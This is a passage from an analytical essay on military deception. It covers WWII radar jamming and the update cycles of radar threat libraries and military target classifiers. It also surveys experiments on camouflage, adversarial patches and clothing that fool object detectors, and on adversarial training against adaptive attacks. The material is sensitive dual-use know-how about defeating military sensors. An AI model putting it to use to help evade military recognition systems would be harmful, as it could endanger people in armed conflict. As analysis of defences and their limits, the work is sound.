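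Harris's official despatch, which Furner quotes, describes sharp falls in bomber losses after each new jamming device, followed by rises as the Germans developed antidotes. This seems to support Luttwak's claim, but it shows only that the Germans eventually responded to effective devices. Testing the claim requires comparing strong devices with weaker ones.

The Mandrel and Tinsel jammers cut losses by about a third at first, according to Price, and the Germans began moving Freya radars to new frequencies within two months. Chaff was far more effective on its first night, yet the first Würzlaus sets took seven weeks to arrive. The Germans thus found a technical remedy more quickly for the weaker device, probably because changing a radar's frequency is easier than making it distinguish aircraft from foil. The new fighter tactics came sooner, but Herrmann had begun work on his before Hamburg.

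Chaff is a better test because it blinded the guns and the fighters on the same night. The fighters largely recovered over the following months, but the guns never fully did. Fighter crews had other ways to find a bomber, while gunners firing through cloud at night had no good substitute for radar. The success of the trick can't explain the difference, because it worked against both.

Secret devices are the clearest exceptions to Luttwak's rule. SN-2 hurt Bomber Command badly, but the British did not counter it while they were unaware of it. The U-boat Command reacted energetically to 10-centimetre radar but chose the wrong remedies. Luttwak's argument is therefore better at predicting how hard the victim will try than how soon he will succeed.

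### An enemy who also chooses

Axelrod and Iliev treat S and P as fixed but acknowledge that a fuller model would let both sides make choices. A defender who understands the rule will be most alert when the stakes are highest, which lowers S just when the deceiver has been waiting to act. The model also assumes that only one side has the trick. But both sides had chaff, and either could end the secret for both by using it, so each side's P depended partly on the other's decision.

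The deceiver also has to guess S, because the only sure way to measure it is to use the trick. An academic complained on a University of Kent blog that the model requires users to guess probabilities and measure "unmeasurables". Even after chaff had been used, it would have been hard to give it a single value of S, since S was low against fighters and high against guns.

Which wrong guess about S loses more depends on the stakes. In the example with stakes from 1 to 6, a deceiver who believes S is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 uses the trick too readily and loses 6% of the trick's value, while one who makes the opposite mistake waits too long and loses 15%. With stakes that double from 1 to 32, using the trick too readily loses 18% and waiting too long loses 9%. A deceiver who is unsure about S should therefore lean towards early use when the stakes are similar, and towards patience when a few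 occasions matter far more than the rest.

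## How long does it take to update a machine that recognises targets?

Whether a trick is worth saving depends partly on how soon the enemy can counter it. If a machine does the observing, that usually means updating the machine. For decades, military aircraft have carried receivers that identify enemy radars automatically, so armed forces were updating machine recognisers long before they had image classifiers. In an emergency, the US Air Force aims to release a correction for such a receiver within 24 hours, but its specialists said in 2021 that even a priority update could take weeks or months. Image classifiers may be quicker to correct. The US Navy reports cutting the time needed to update its mine-hunting software from six months to a few days, though its suppliers' figures don't fully agree.

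### The threat library

A radar-warning receiver detects radar pulses that reach the aircraft and measures properties such as their frequency, length and spacing. It compares the measurements with a stored list of known radars, called the threat library. In the Mitchell Institute's *AA Ep. 199 Transcript* (2024), from a podcast on air power, the host describes matching the signal to a file in the library, deciding how to counter it, and then transmitting the countermeasure. Metox, the U-boats' receiver, could only alert the crew to a nearby radar, whereas a modern receiver also identifies the radar. An enemy can therefore defeat the identification by sending pulses that match no entry or the wrong one.

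Suppose an entry covers a radar whose pulses are 990 to 1,010 microseconds apart, and the enemy changes the interval to 1,100. The receiver may report an unknown signal or confuse the radar with another type. Engineers could widen the entry to cover 900 to 1,200 microseconds, but then it might also match signals from a friendly aircraft or a ship's navigation radar. To avoid this, they need data on many transmitters besides the enemy's. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual that governs this work, divides the data by colour: red for adversaries, grey for other foreign forces, blue for US forces and white for commercial systems.

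The library is part of a mission data file, while the code that uses it is in a separate operational flight program. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the Air Force, explains that changing the file is much quicker than changing the code. The Air Force therefore sometimes works around a problem in the code by adding to the file. These workarounds eventually make the software inflexible and reduce its performance, so a quick fix for one deception can make the next one harder to counter.

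### Official goals and reported times

The manual sets a different pace for each priority. For emergency changes, which begin during combat, the reprogramming centre works around the clock and aims to release new data within 24 hours. For urgent changes, typically in a crisis, it aims for 72 hours. Routine changes usually wait for the next scheduled update. The 24 and 72 hours start when the command validates the need for a change, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and much of the time needed to diagnose it.

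The manual also allows some shortcuts. A centre can begin work before intelligence analysts have confirmed that a new signal is genuine, and it can recommend interim tactics to aircrews while they wait for the new file. German night fighters countered chaff in the same order in 1943, first with new tactics and later with new equipment. In an emergency, the centre still has to test the change in the laboratory, but it sends out the file before checking that it works with the equipment that loads it onto aircraft.

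Vedula and colleagues asked the specialists responsible for each step how long it took. The best case was an emergency update for a single radar or jammer, and the worst was typically a low-priority job with several delays, such as a broken computer or an absent specialist. The table gives their answers for a change to the mission data file.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
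| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | Immediate, or 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Store it where others can use it | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Assemble the intelligence on the transmitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new mission data | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

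In the average case, an update takes a little over seven months after the signal is collected, including six months to write the mission data. In the best case, the steps add up to about two weeks. But Vedula and colleagues write that even in the best case an update can take weeks or months. They blame much of the delay on testing, which requires engineers to build a simulation of the threat first. They separately report testing times of 6 to 24 months, depending on the aircraft. Those times are probably for changes to the flight program, since testing that long could not fit into an update that takes weeks. All the times are estimates from interviews, not measurements.

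Routine updates have often come at fixed intervals. In Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, says the Air Force updated its F-15s and B-52s every three months. The wing reprograms more than 70 systems across the Air Force. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, described the older practice as an "industrial model" with a new file once or twice a year. An enemy who introduced a new signal at a random moment would have about 45 days, on average, before the next quarterly release, even if engineers could write the correction in an afternoon. He would have longer if he knew the schedule and introduced the signal just after a release.

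Koslov's goal was three hours from the first detection of a threat to an updated file, anywhere in the world. He called this a "moonshot" and said that the terabytes of data he expected could not yet travel from the front fast enough. To send even one terabyte in an hour, a unit would need a connection of about 2.2 gigabits a second, and it might be on a Pacific island with an enemy jamming its links. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that updates took weeks to months in the Cold War and now need to take days or even hours, though the newer figure is again a requirement rather than a measured result.

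In a December 2024 interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Fenner declined to say how long an update currently takes. Aircraft such as the F-35 record signals during a mission, and after they land their data goes to engineers in the United States, who look for changes worth adding to the file. Fenner most wanted software to pick out the unusual signals automatically. After that, he wanted equipment to find them during the flight, so that engineers could start before the aircraft landed. Both would reduce the time spent on noticing and diagnosis, which the manual's 24-hour goal leaves out.

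Some radars can change their signals during an engagement. Vedula and colleagues argue that an update against these radars would have to arrive within seconds or minutes, which is too fast for any process that sends data to a distant laboratory. The proposed answer is cognitive electronic warfare, in which equipment on the aircraft would analyse a new signal and devise a countermeasure. Koslov said in 2023 that this was "pretty far away".

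### Mission data for the F-35

The F-35 fighter relies heavily on its mission data, and early updates to that data were very slow. In the summer of 2017, a laboratory began writing files for a new version of the aircraft's software. It needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report for the 2017 fiscal year by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing weapons tests. This was a complete set for a major trial rather than a correction for one radar, so the figure doesn't show how long an emergency update would have taken.

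According to the report, cumbersome software tools and poor laboratory equipment were to blame. The laboratory could not generate enough signals to imitate a modern air defence, in which many missile systems and radars transmit at once. The Pentagon had set aside $45 million in 2014–15 for improvements, but the F-35 programme office did not start the contracts. The laboratory then bought 16 better signal generators, but their installation had to wait until November 2017 for a contract to certify the security of the new arrangement. Certification would take about another year. Three years later, DOT&E found that the laboratory still lacked the equipment to test the files fully under realistic conditions.

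More recent accounts describe much faster work, but they come from the organisations that did it. DVIDS's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time*, a US Navy press release, describes a file with more than 100 changes based on new intelligence. The Navy needed it quickly because the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* and a Marine F-35 squadron had been ordered from the Pacific to the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an October 2024 Navy press release, apparently about the same update, which says the team cut "days" off the timeline and halved the production time. If half the production time was a matter of days, the whole was probably no more than a few weeks. However, production is only one stage, and the release doesn't say how long it took to collect the intelligence.

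Another Air Force team had to prepare a file for Ukraine's F-16s, which use a system the team had never worked on. According to DVIDS, the team understood the system within two weeks, then travelled to a partner country's laboratory to develop and test the file. The squadron's director called this "unheard of" and "not our standard operating procedure". It is evidence of how quickly a capable team can learn a new system when its superiors let it depart from the usual process, but the two weeks don't include developing and testing the file.

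The Air Force has also tried to make faster procedures official. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a wartime method in which engineers do a shorter review and tell the commander what risk that leaves. The commander can then decide whether using a new file that may contain an error is worse than flying another mission without it. The right choice depends on how many aircraft are being lost to the enemy's trick. If flying without the new file would probably mean losing two aircraft a day, five more days of checks would mean losing ten, so the checks would be worthwhile only if they prevented errors that would lead to more than ten losses.

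### Retraining a classifier

An engineer can sometimes correct a threat library from good measurements of a single radar, but a classifier usually needs many examples, because nobody can describe a camouflaged truck with a few ranges of numbers. The update therefore begins with recovering and labelling images that the classifier got wrong. Engineers mix these with old images before retraining, because training on new images alone can make a classifier worse at recognising targets it previously recognised. Synthetic images can replace some of the real ones, but only after someone knows what the deception looks like.

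Ukraine has had to build this process during a war. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes a team called Avengers at the Ministry of Defence. In 2022 the team trained models to track Russian vehicles, using footage from fixed cameras along major roads. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few vehicles passed the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team now needed to analyse drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles. The change in viewpoint made new data necessary, even though the Russians had not deceived the models.

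Labelling was the first large task. The ministry did not have enough staff, so volunteers and private companies helped, and the team wrote common rules on details such as image resolution and season to keep the labels consistent. This produced a large standard dataset that developers can filter, for example to show only footage taken at a certain altitude by a certain type of camera. When a model starts to fail in a particular setting, its developer can quickly find the relevant older images and label only the new ones.

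The team tests the model on images kept out of its training, because a model may recognise an image it has trained on without being able to recognise similar ones. The test set for a Russian tank includes images of it in different colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

Testing therefore needs more examples of the new trick, beyond those used in training. Suppose the retrained classifier recognises every camouflaged truck in a test of n images. If its true success rate were only p, the chance of such a perfect result would be p multiplied by itself n times. To reduce that chance to 5%, the test needs

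n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

images. Ruling out a success rate of 90% or less requires 29 images without a miss, and ruling out 99% or less requires 299. If drones photograph ten different trucks with the new camouflage each day, collecting the test images takes three days in the first case and a month in the second. Several frames of the same truck do not count as separate tests, because a classifier that recognises one will probably recognise the others. An army can therefore field a rough remedy much sooner than it can show that the remedy is reliable.

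The clearest time for any single step comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones whose classifier recognises drones and cruise missiles by sound rather than from images. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates the software of all the stations remotely. The week does not include training, testing or the time taken to notice the new type. Zvook may be easier to update than most systems, because its stations stay in known places and were designed to send their detections to a central network.

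Ukrainian developers prefer several small models to one large one. Each handles a narrower task, such as footage from one type of drone, and trains on a smaller dataset. CSIS reports that small models are more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive model, run on cheap chips with little computing power, and are quick to retrain. They also need less testing after a change, since correcting the model for one camera doesn't alter the models for other cameras. But a trick that works against several types of camera may require several corrections. CSIS doesn't say how long it takes to retrain a small model, so it is hard to estimate how many days the approach saves.

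In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield archive to more developers. The archive holds millions of videos, according to a New York Times report relayed by DroneXL, and some show drivers swerving and soldiers throwing things at approaching drones. Ukrainian companies and firms from allied countries may train models on the videos but cannot take them away, and a ministry centre manages access. The ministry had already let some vetted developers train on selected data in a similar way, so the main changes are the scale and the inclusion of foreign firms.

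The archive should help most when a deception resembles something drones have already filmed. A developer who needs pictures of vehicles under nets may find thousands there instead of waiting for new missions. The archive contains nothing useful about a new deception, such as trucks in an unfamiliar striped pattern, until a drone has filmed examples and a person has labelled them correctly. Even then, the wait may be shorter than it was before the archive, because every company with access can use footage that one unit collected.

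### The Navy's mine-hunting models

The most specific claims about retraining come from the US Navy's Project AMMO, whose underwater vehicles search for mines. Its five software suppliers signed prototype agreements in autumn 2022. In Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit report that the time needed to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. The Navy used the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023.

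The models needed frequent updates even without an enemy trying to deceive them. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, explains that existing recognisers were built for uniform seabeds with little marine life. They cannot reliably tell targets from clutter in coastal waters, where seabeds vary and animals are abundant. A mine-hunting team that moves to a new coast may therefore need new training data before it encounters any new mines.

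The suppliers' figures are harder to interpret. Domino Data Lab, one of the five firms, claims that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. A summary of another Domino case study gives two weeks for each step. By Domino's figures, retraining and deploying a model used to take 18 months in total, but the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit say an update took six months.

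The official percentage fits Domino's claim about deployment better than its claim about retraining. Going from six months to six days is a cut of about 97%, compared with more than 98% for going from 12 months to six days and about 92% for going from six months to two weeks. The difference may arise because the Navy counted only the part of the process that follows training, or because the two sides used different starting dates.

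All these figures come from organisations with an interest in the programme's success. Verdict quotes a Navy officer as saying that the new models "were trained against an expanded threat environment", but he was a manager of the programme. An independent test would record when a vehicle first missed a new type of mine, when its operators found out, and when every vehicle had a model that recognised it. The improvement is still plausible, because much of the old delay probably came from moving models by hand between separate organisations and systems, which shared software can make much faster.

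The Navy expanded the work in 2026. Baird Maritime, relaying an interview by Reuters, reports that Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that could teach underwater drones to identify new types of mines in a matter of days. Tom's Hardware adds that the Navy intends to use it in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran has laid mines. The software is meant to monitor the models in the field so that operators can spot failures and send out corrections without returning the problem to a laboratory. The Navy expects updates to take days, but no measured result from Hormuz supports that estimate yet.

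Monitoring may be the most valuable part, because a six-day update is little help if a mistake takes six months to find. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, from another of the five firms, notes that the Navy had struggled to monitor and improve its models once they were in use. If a vehicle takes a disguised mine for a rock, the Navy may learn of the mistake only from a later search by another sensor or a diver, or from an explosion.

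### Which step takes longest?

The reported times cover such different parts of the process that comparing them directly would be misleading.

| Update | Time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threat library | 24 hours (goal) | From a validated need to the release of the data | Department of the Air Force |
| Priority change for one known radar or jammer | Weeks or months | The whole process | Vedula and colleagues, from interviews |
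| Full set of F-35 mission data, 2017 | 12–15 months | Writing and verifying the files | DOT&E |
| New drone sound in Ukraine | About a week | Collecting the recordings | CSIS, from interviews |
| Mine-hunting model, 2023 | A few days | A model update, with unclear start and end points | US Navy and Defense Innovation Unit |
| Mine-hunting model | 6 days or two weeks for each step | Retraining, then deployment | Domino Data Lab |

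The slowest steps in updating a threat library are assembling the intelligence, writing the data and testing it, while the evidence suggests that for classifiers they are collecting and labelling examples. Domino's "retraining" probably includes preparing data and comparing models as well as the computer's work. If Domino's six-day figures are right, retraining and deployment together take 12 days, and collecting examples of a rare object, such as a new mine, could easily take longer. Zvook's week was possible because many drones fly over its microphones.

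Institutional delays can be longer than all of these. Clark and colleagues estimate that the American system adds weeks for reviews of classified information, months for moving money between budgets and years for formal approval of major programmes. A correction to an existing model should not need that formal approval, and often should not need money moved between budgets. It may still need a review of classified information, since images that reveal a classifier's weakness are likely to be secret.

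Installation can also be slow. Defense Daily's *Slow Software Loading Process Delayed F-35 Updates* reports that slow loading held up updates until a later version of the software fixed the problem. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian company ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its target-recognition module to a new type of drone. But installation can be fast when people have prepared for it. Air Force Reserve Command describes a demonstration in which programmers in Utah updated applications for an F-35, and the aircraft flew with the updates in California less than 24 hours later. The programmers had no new threat to analyse, so that time covers only the end of the process.

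Koslov's best example of a failed installation came from Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise. A unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was not in its files and "lost" several aircraft. Its intelligence staff sent the data to the specialists in Florida, who returned a new file in less than a day, in time for the next mission. Nobody told the unit that the file had arrived, so it flew without it and lost aircraft again. On the third day the unit loaded the file, and the threat no longer worked.

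## How well does a visual deception survive retraining in experiments?

An update helps only if the retrained classifier resists the deception that fooled the old one. In several recent experiments, training on suitable pictures restored about 40% to 70% of the detection performance lost to a deception. The amount restored depends on how the deception works and whether the deceiver can study the retrained classifier and adapt to it.

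### Four kinds of visual deception

The simplest way to fool a classifier is to make an object look unlike anything in its training data, for example by painting stripes on a truck. The camera still records the wheels, cab and cargo bed. If engineers retrain the classifier on labelled pictures of striped trucks, it can learn to rely on those parts instead of the paint, and the deception stops working.

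A deceiver can also design a pattern to fool a particular model. Software works out how small changes to the pattern would affect the model's confidence, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats this many times. The resulting adversarial pattern may be a printed patch or cover a whole vehicle or set of clothes. The object is still visible, so retraining the model on new examples helps here too. But the deceiver can then run the same search on the retrained model and may find another pattern that works.

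Concealment removes information from the picture. Two self-propelled howitzers may differ mainly in the shape of the turret, and a net over the turret hides that difference. Training can teach a classifier to make better use of what remains visible, such as the barrel or the tracks, but if the two vehicles look the same under the net, the classifier has to guess.

A decoy that matches the real object in everything the sensor measures leaves the classifier nothing to learn. Suppose a camera cannot tell a real missile launcher from an inflatable copy. The training set then contains the same kind of picture under two different labels, and more pictures only repeat the contradiction. The rules of probability give

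odds that it is real = (number of real launchers / number of decoys) × (chance that a real one looks like this / chance that a decoy looks like this)

For a perfect copy, the last fraction is 1. With 10 launchers and 30 decoys, the odds that any picture shows a real launcher are then 1 to 3. Retraining can't change those odds, but adding another sensor can. If 90% of real launchers but only 20% of decoys look warm to a thermal camera, a warm image multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the chance that the launcher is real from 25% to 60%. The deceiver can respond by heating the decoys, which brings the fraction back towards 1.

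Real camouflage often combines these effects. A net looks unfamiliar and also hides part of the vehicle, so researchers need an experiment to find out how much of its effect retraining can remove.

### Preparing for camouflage with edited photographs

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested whether engineers could prepare a detector for camouflage without training it on real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The team, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, began with 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes. They then instructed image-editing programs in writing to add camouflage without changing the vehicles' shape or the scene around them. Each new picture kept its original label because the type of vehicle in it had not changed. Software drew the boxes around the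 vehicles, and people corrected its mistakes.

The test used 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. Of these, 93 showed foliage, 141 showed netting, and 69 showed multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several types of sensor. Such photographs could be found for only seven of the 15 classes, and ones showing multi-spectral camouflage for only four. Six of the seven classes have a similar arrangement of barrel, turret, hull and tracks, so the detector could not tell those six apart by a tank-like shape alone.

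Stein and colleagues scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds most of the objects in each class, labels them correctly and raises few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and they averaged the score over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. The table gives the average of three training runs. In all but the first and last rows, altered pictures made up a quarter of the training mix.

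| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added to some | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With edits by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With edits by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
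| Half edits by fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Camouflage cost the original detector 29.8 points. Edits by Qwen, the better of the two editing programs, won back 13.1 of them, or 44%. The gain was 20.1 points for foliage (62% of the loss) and 14.4 for netting (55%). The detector was no worse at recognising uncamouflaged vehicles. (The score for all camouflage is not an average of the three columns beside it, because it comes from a fresh calculation on the pooled pictures.)

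The team achieved these gains without showing Qwen or the detector any pictures of camouflaged targets. A written description was enough, probably because the general image collections used to train Qwen contain plenty of leaves and nets. An army could therefore start preparing a remedy as soon as it could describe the camouflage it expected, even before the enemy used it. In Axelrod's model, such advance work reduces the value of saving a trick for later. The army would still have to test and install the new detector.

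Multi-spectral camouflage is rarer in ordinary photographs, and Qwen's first attempts at it looked less realistic. Training the detector on them lowered its score from 75.4 to 70.9. The score improved only after the team fine-tuned Qwen (trained it a little further) on 14 pairs of pictures, each pairing a real vehicle under multi-spectral camouflage with a copy from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. When the fine-tuned version's edits made up half of the training mix, the detector scored 79.8, which is 4.4 points above the original detector, recovering about 39% of the loss. The same mix did less well on foliage and netting.

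To test how much realism mattered, the team also trained a detector on photographs with black bars covering 20% to 40% of the picture. This training gained 5.8 points overall, almost half as much as Qwen's edits. Some of the benefit therefore came from practice with partly hidden vehicles, which requires no knowledge of the enemy's camouflage. Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen's edits beat the black bars by 15.6 points.

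Even the best detector stayed 16.7 points below the uncamouflaged score. The camouflage may have concealed details that no training could restore, or the edited pictures may not have looked enough like real camouflage. Separating these explanations would require training a detector on pictures of real camouflaged vehicles and seeing how much better it did. Stein and colleagues did not make that comparison, and such pictures are scarce.

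The 13.1-point gain may also be somewhat optimistic. Stein and colleagues focused on the mix in which a quarter of the pictures were edited because it scored best. When half the pictures were Qwen's edits, the gain was only 4.7 points, and a detector trained only on edits did slightly worse than the original. An army preparing for camouflage it had never seen would have no test pictures for choosing the mix. It might also choose the wrong editing program, since using Flux's edits in the same proportion produced a gain of only 4.6 points.

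The biggest limitation is the viewpoint. Nearly all the test pictures were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the main difficulty was identifying which vehicle it was. A drone high above a treeline has to find the vehicle first. The vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a net can remove most of the detail that made recognition possible in the close-ups, so retraining would probably recover less.

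### Do patterns work on models they were not made for?

Retraining produces a somewhat different model, so almost any update would defeat an adversarial pattern that worked only on the exact model it was made for. If the pattern works on many models, engineers have to train on examples of it or find some other defence.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this with vehicles in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. Their software repaints a vehicle in a photograph to resemble its surroundings, or something common in that type of scene, such as trees or water. It also adjusts the result to lower a chosen detector's confidence. The table shows scores on everyday photographs from COCO, a large public collection. These scores require only 50% overlap, so they are not comparable with those in the TNO study.

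| Detector | Normal vehicles | Repainted to fool this detector | Repainted to fool another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | 91.4 | 15.9 | 40.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 88.3 | not tested | 30.2–34.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 90.7 | not tested | 39.0–39.6 |

Repainting designed against Faster R-CNN was about two-thirds as effective on ViTDet as repainting designed against ViTDet itself, and the same was true in reverse. Transfer was even stronger on aerial pictures of cars in New Zealand, where repainting made for ViTDet reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 11.4, while repainting made for Faster R-CNN reduced it only to 22.9. An army that swapped one standard detector for another would therefore get limited protection.

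Part of the effect did not depend on any detector. When Fang and colleagues repainted the COCO vehicles to match their surroundings without trying to fool a model, Faster R-CNN's score still fell from 85.6 to about 66, between a quarter and a third of the full drop. This part of the deception is ordinary camouflage and would transfer to any detector that relied on contrast or familiar colours.

The experiment shows that the repainting survives a change of model, but it did not test a detector retrained on repainted vehicles. The only defences tested were two filters that smooth the picture before it reaches the detector. The more effective filter raised Faster R-CNN's score from 15.0 to 29.8 for vehicles that matched their immediate surroundings, still far below normal.

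The experiment also provides little evidence about paint on a real vehicle. The software edited each photograph separately, so it could choose the best colours for that view. In the physical test, the team projected the edited pictures onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. All 15 pictures lowered the detector's confidence below the threshold for a detection, but the camera stayed close to the projector's line of sight.

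Hiding a vehicle from a moving camera is harder than hiding it from a fixed one. *ALLUDE* (2026) tests a new vehicle pattern and several published ones on a computer model of an Audi. The new pattern reduced the score of the detector it was designed to defeat to zero in all nine weather conditions, but no pattern kept the car hidden in every view from a moving camera. Tests from fixed viewpoints can therefore exaggerate how well a pattern would work against a drone, which may need only one good view to find its target.

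### What happens when the deceiver adapts?

Training a model on adversarial patterns, or on similar distortions, is called adversarial training. A fair test of any such defence needs both the old pattern and a new one made with knowledge of the defence, called an adaptive attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat published defences that had seemed strong mainly because they made it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve the pattern.

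More recent defences have had similar trouble. NAPGuard, published in 2024, finds adversarial patches so that the detector can ignore them. In June 2025, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported adaptive attacks on a person detector protected by NAPGuard. Against a patch, NAPGuard raised the detector's score from 37.3 to 47.0. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing, the protected detector scored 2.2 and 0.4, hardly better than with no protection. NAPGuard was designed for patches, but a deceiver can choose clothing instead. The year between the two publications is only an upper limit on how long the defence would have lasted, because an attacker could have started work the day NAPGuard was published.

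*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports detector scores for each stage of a countermeasure cycle, using a simulated person in a patterned shirt and trousers. An ordinary detector scored 88.5 when the clothes had a random pattern and 0.03 when they had an adversarial one. A detector that had undergone adversarial training scored 62.65 against the same adversarial pattern. The team then made a new pattern against that detector, and its score dropped to 5.97.

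The detector behind the 62.65 score was trained on faint noise spread across whole pictures and had never seen the clothes, so its partial recovery came from a general gain in robustness. The score therefore does not measure how a detector trained on captured clothing would perform. Such training would probably have worked better against the old pattern, but there is no obvious reason it would have stopped the new one.

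PBCAT, Li and colleagues' method, held up much better. It trains the detector on small, strong patches and on faint noise over the whole picture at the same time. The table compares the results for Faster R-CNN, where a box again has to overlap the true one by at least 50% to count.

| Experiment | No adversarial pattern | Ordinary detector, attacked | Trained detector, old pattern | Trained detector, new pattern |
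|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, clothing | 88.5 | 0.03 | 62.65 | 5.97 |
| Li and colleagues, patch | 96.2 | 37.3 | not reported | 77.6 |
| Li and colleagues, repeating clothing pattern | 86.4 | 0.2 | not reported | 60.2 |
| Li and colleagues, camouflage-like clothing | 86.4 | 0.3 | not reported | 56.4 |

PBCAT thus recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance in all three tests, even though the attacker had adapted. It barely affected the detection of people without adversarial patterns, and it took about as much computation as ordinary training. The benefit was less consistent on other detectors. On DN-DETR, the score against the repeating pattern rose only from 0.3 to 16.8.

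A stronger attack might reduce these scores. Li and colleagues also tested a detector trained only on faint noise, which scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two kinds of clothing. Zhang and colleagues apparently used the same detector and lowered its score to 5.97 with a pattern that did not have to repeat or resemble camouflage, which gave their software more freedom to search. Neither team reports testing PBCAT against that pattern.

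The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained a detector on patches alone, it scored 1.6 and 0.8 against the two kinds of clothing. Much larger training patches did not solve the problem either, perhaps because they hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from the picture.

Retraining on a wider variety of examples can help even against patterns that were not among them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a collection of 94,000 pictures with 94 types of patch and used part of it to retrain three patch-finding programs. They then tested the programs on two types of patch left out of the training. Against one of these, the detector's score with a program called SAC rose from 4.2 before retraining to 71.3 afterwards. With another program, Adyolo, it rose only from 18.3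 to 22.4. As with edited photographs of camouflage, engineers can do this retraining before they meet a pattern, but they cannot be sure it will work.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, while a program called PAD remained fairly robust. They explain that PAD's large, complex model makes it hard to calculate how to improve a pattern against it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about a similar situation, so PAD's resistance may last only until someone finds a better way to calculate this. PAD also takes about 32 seconds to process each picture, which is far too long for a drone in flight.

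Their results offer a small test of Luttwak's idea that a less effective device may outlast a very effective one. A strong patch lowered the detectors' average score to 33.9, and SAC, before retraining, brought it back to 52.4. A more natural-looking patch lowered the score only to 73.5, and SAC made no difference to it. Even after SAC, the strong patch did more damage than the natural-looking one. A deceiver would prefer the natural-looking patch only if people were also watching, or if he expected a much better defense than SAC.

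In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made a patch against a person detector, retrained the detector on it, and made a new patch against the retrained detector. They repeated this cycle through five retrained versions. They also compared each patch with a plain grey square to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of a person.

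The detector scored 52 out of 100 with grey squares, on the stricter measure that averages over several required overlaps. In the simplest version of the experiment, where each retraining used only the latest patch, adversarial patches lowered the score by another 10 points on average across all rounds. Retraining helped against the earliest patches, but later patches did more damage on average than the first ones, and no version of the detector fully recovered.

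When each retraining used three new patches but none from earlier rounds, the detector became worse at resisting the patches from the round before, so a deceiver could reuse old patches. Including all the earlier patches in the training solved this problem but required keeping and reusing a growing collection. Five rounds were too few to show whether the detector would eventually win. Bayer and colleagues say only that later detectors tended to do better on average, whatever the training method.

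They needed about three and a half hours to make each patch on a single powerful desktop computer. That is much less than even the six days Domino Data Lab claims for retraining a mine-hunting model, though the deceiver would still have to print the patch or paint it on his equipment. The patch may also work less well from farther away. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, the undefended detector's score rose from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres. All these patch and clothing experiments involved people, mostly in digital pictures, and a vehicle seen from a drone would usually be much farther away.

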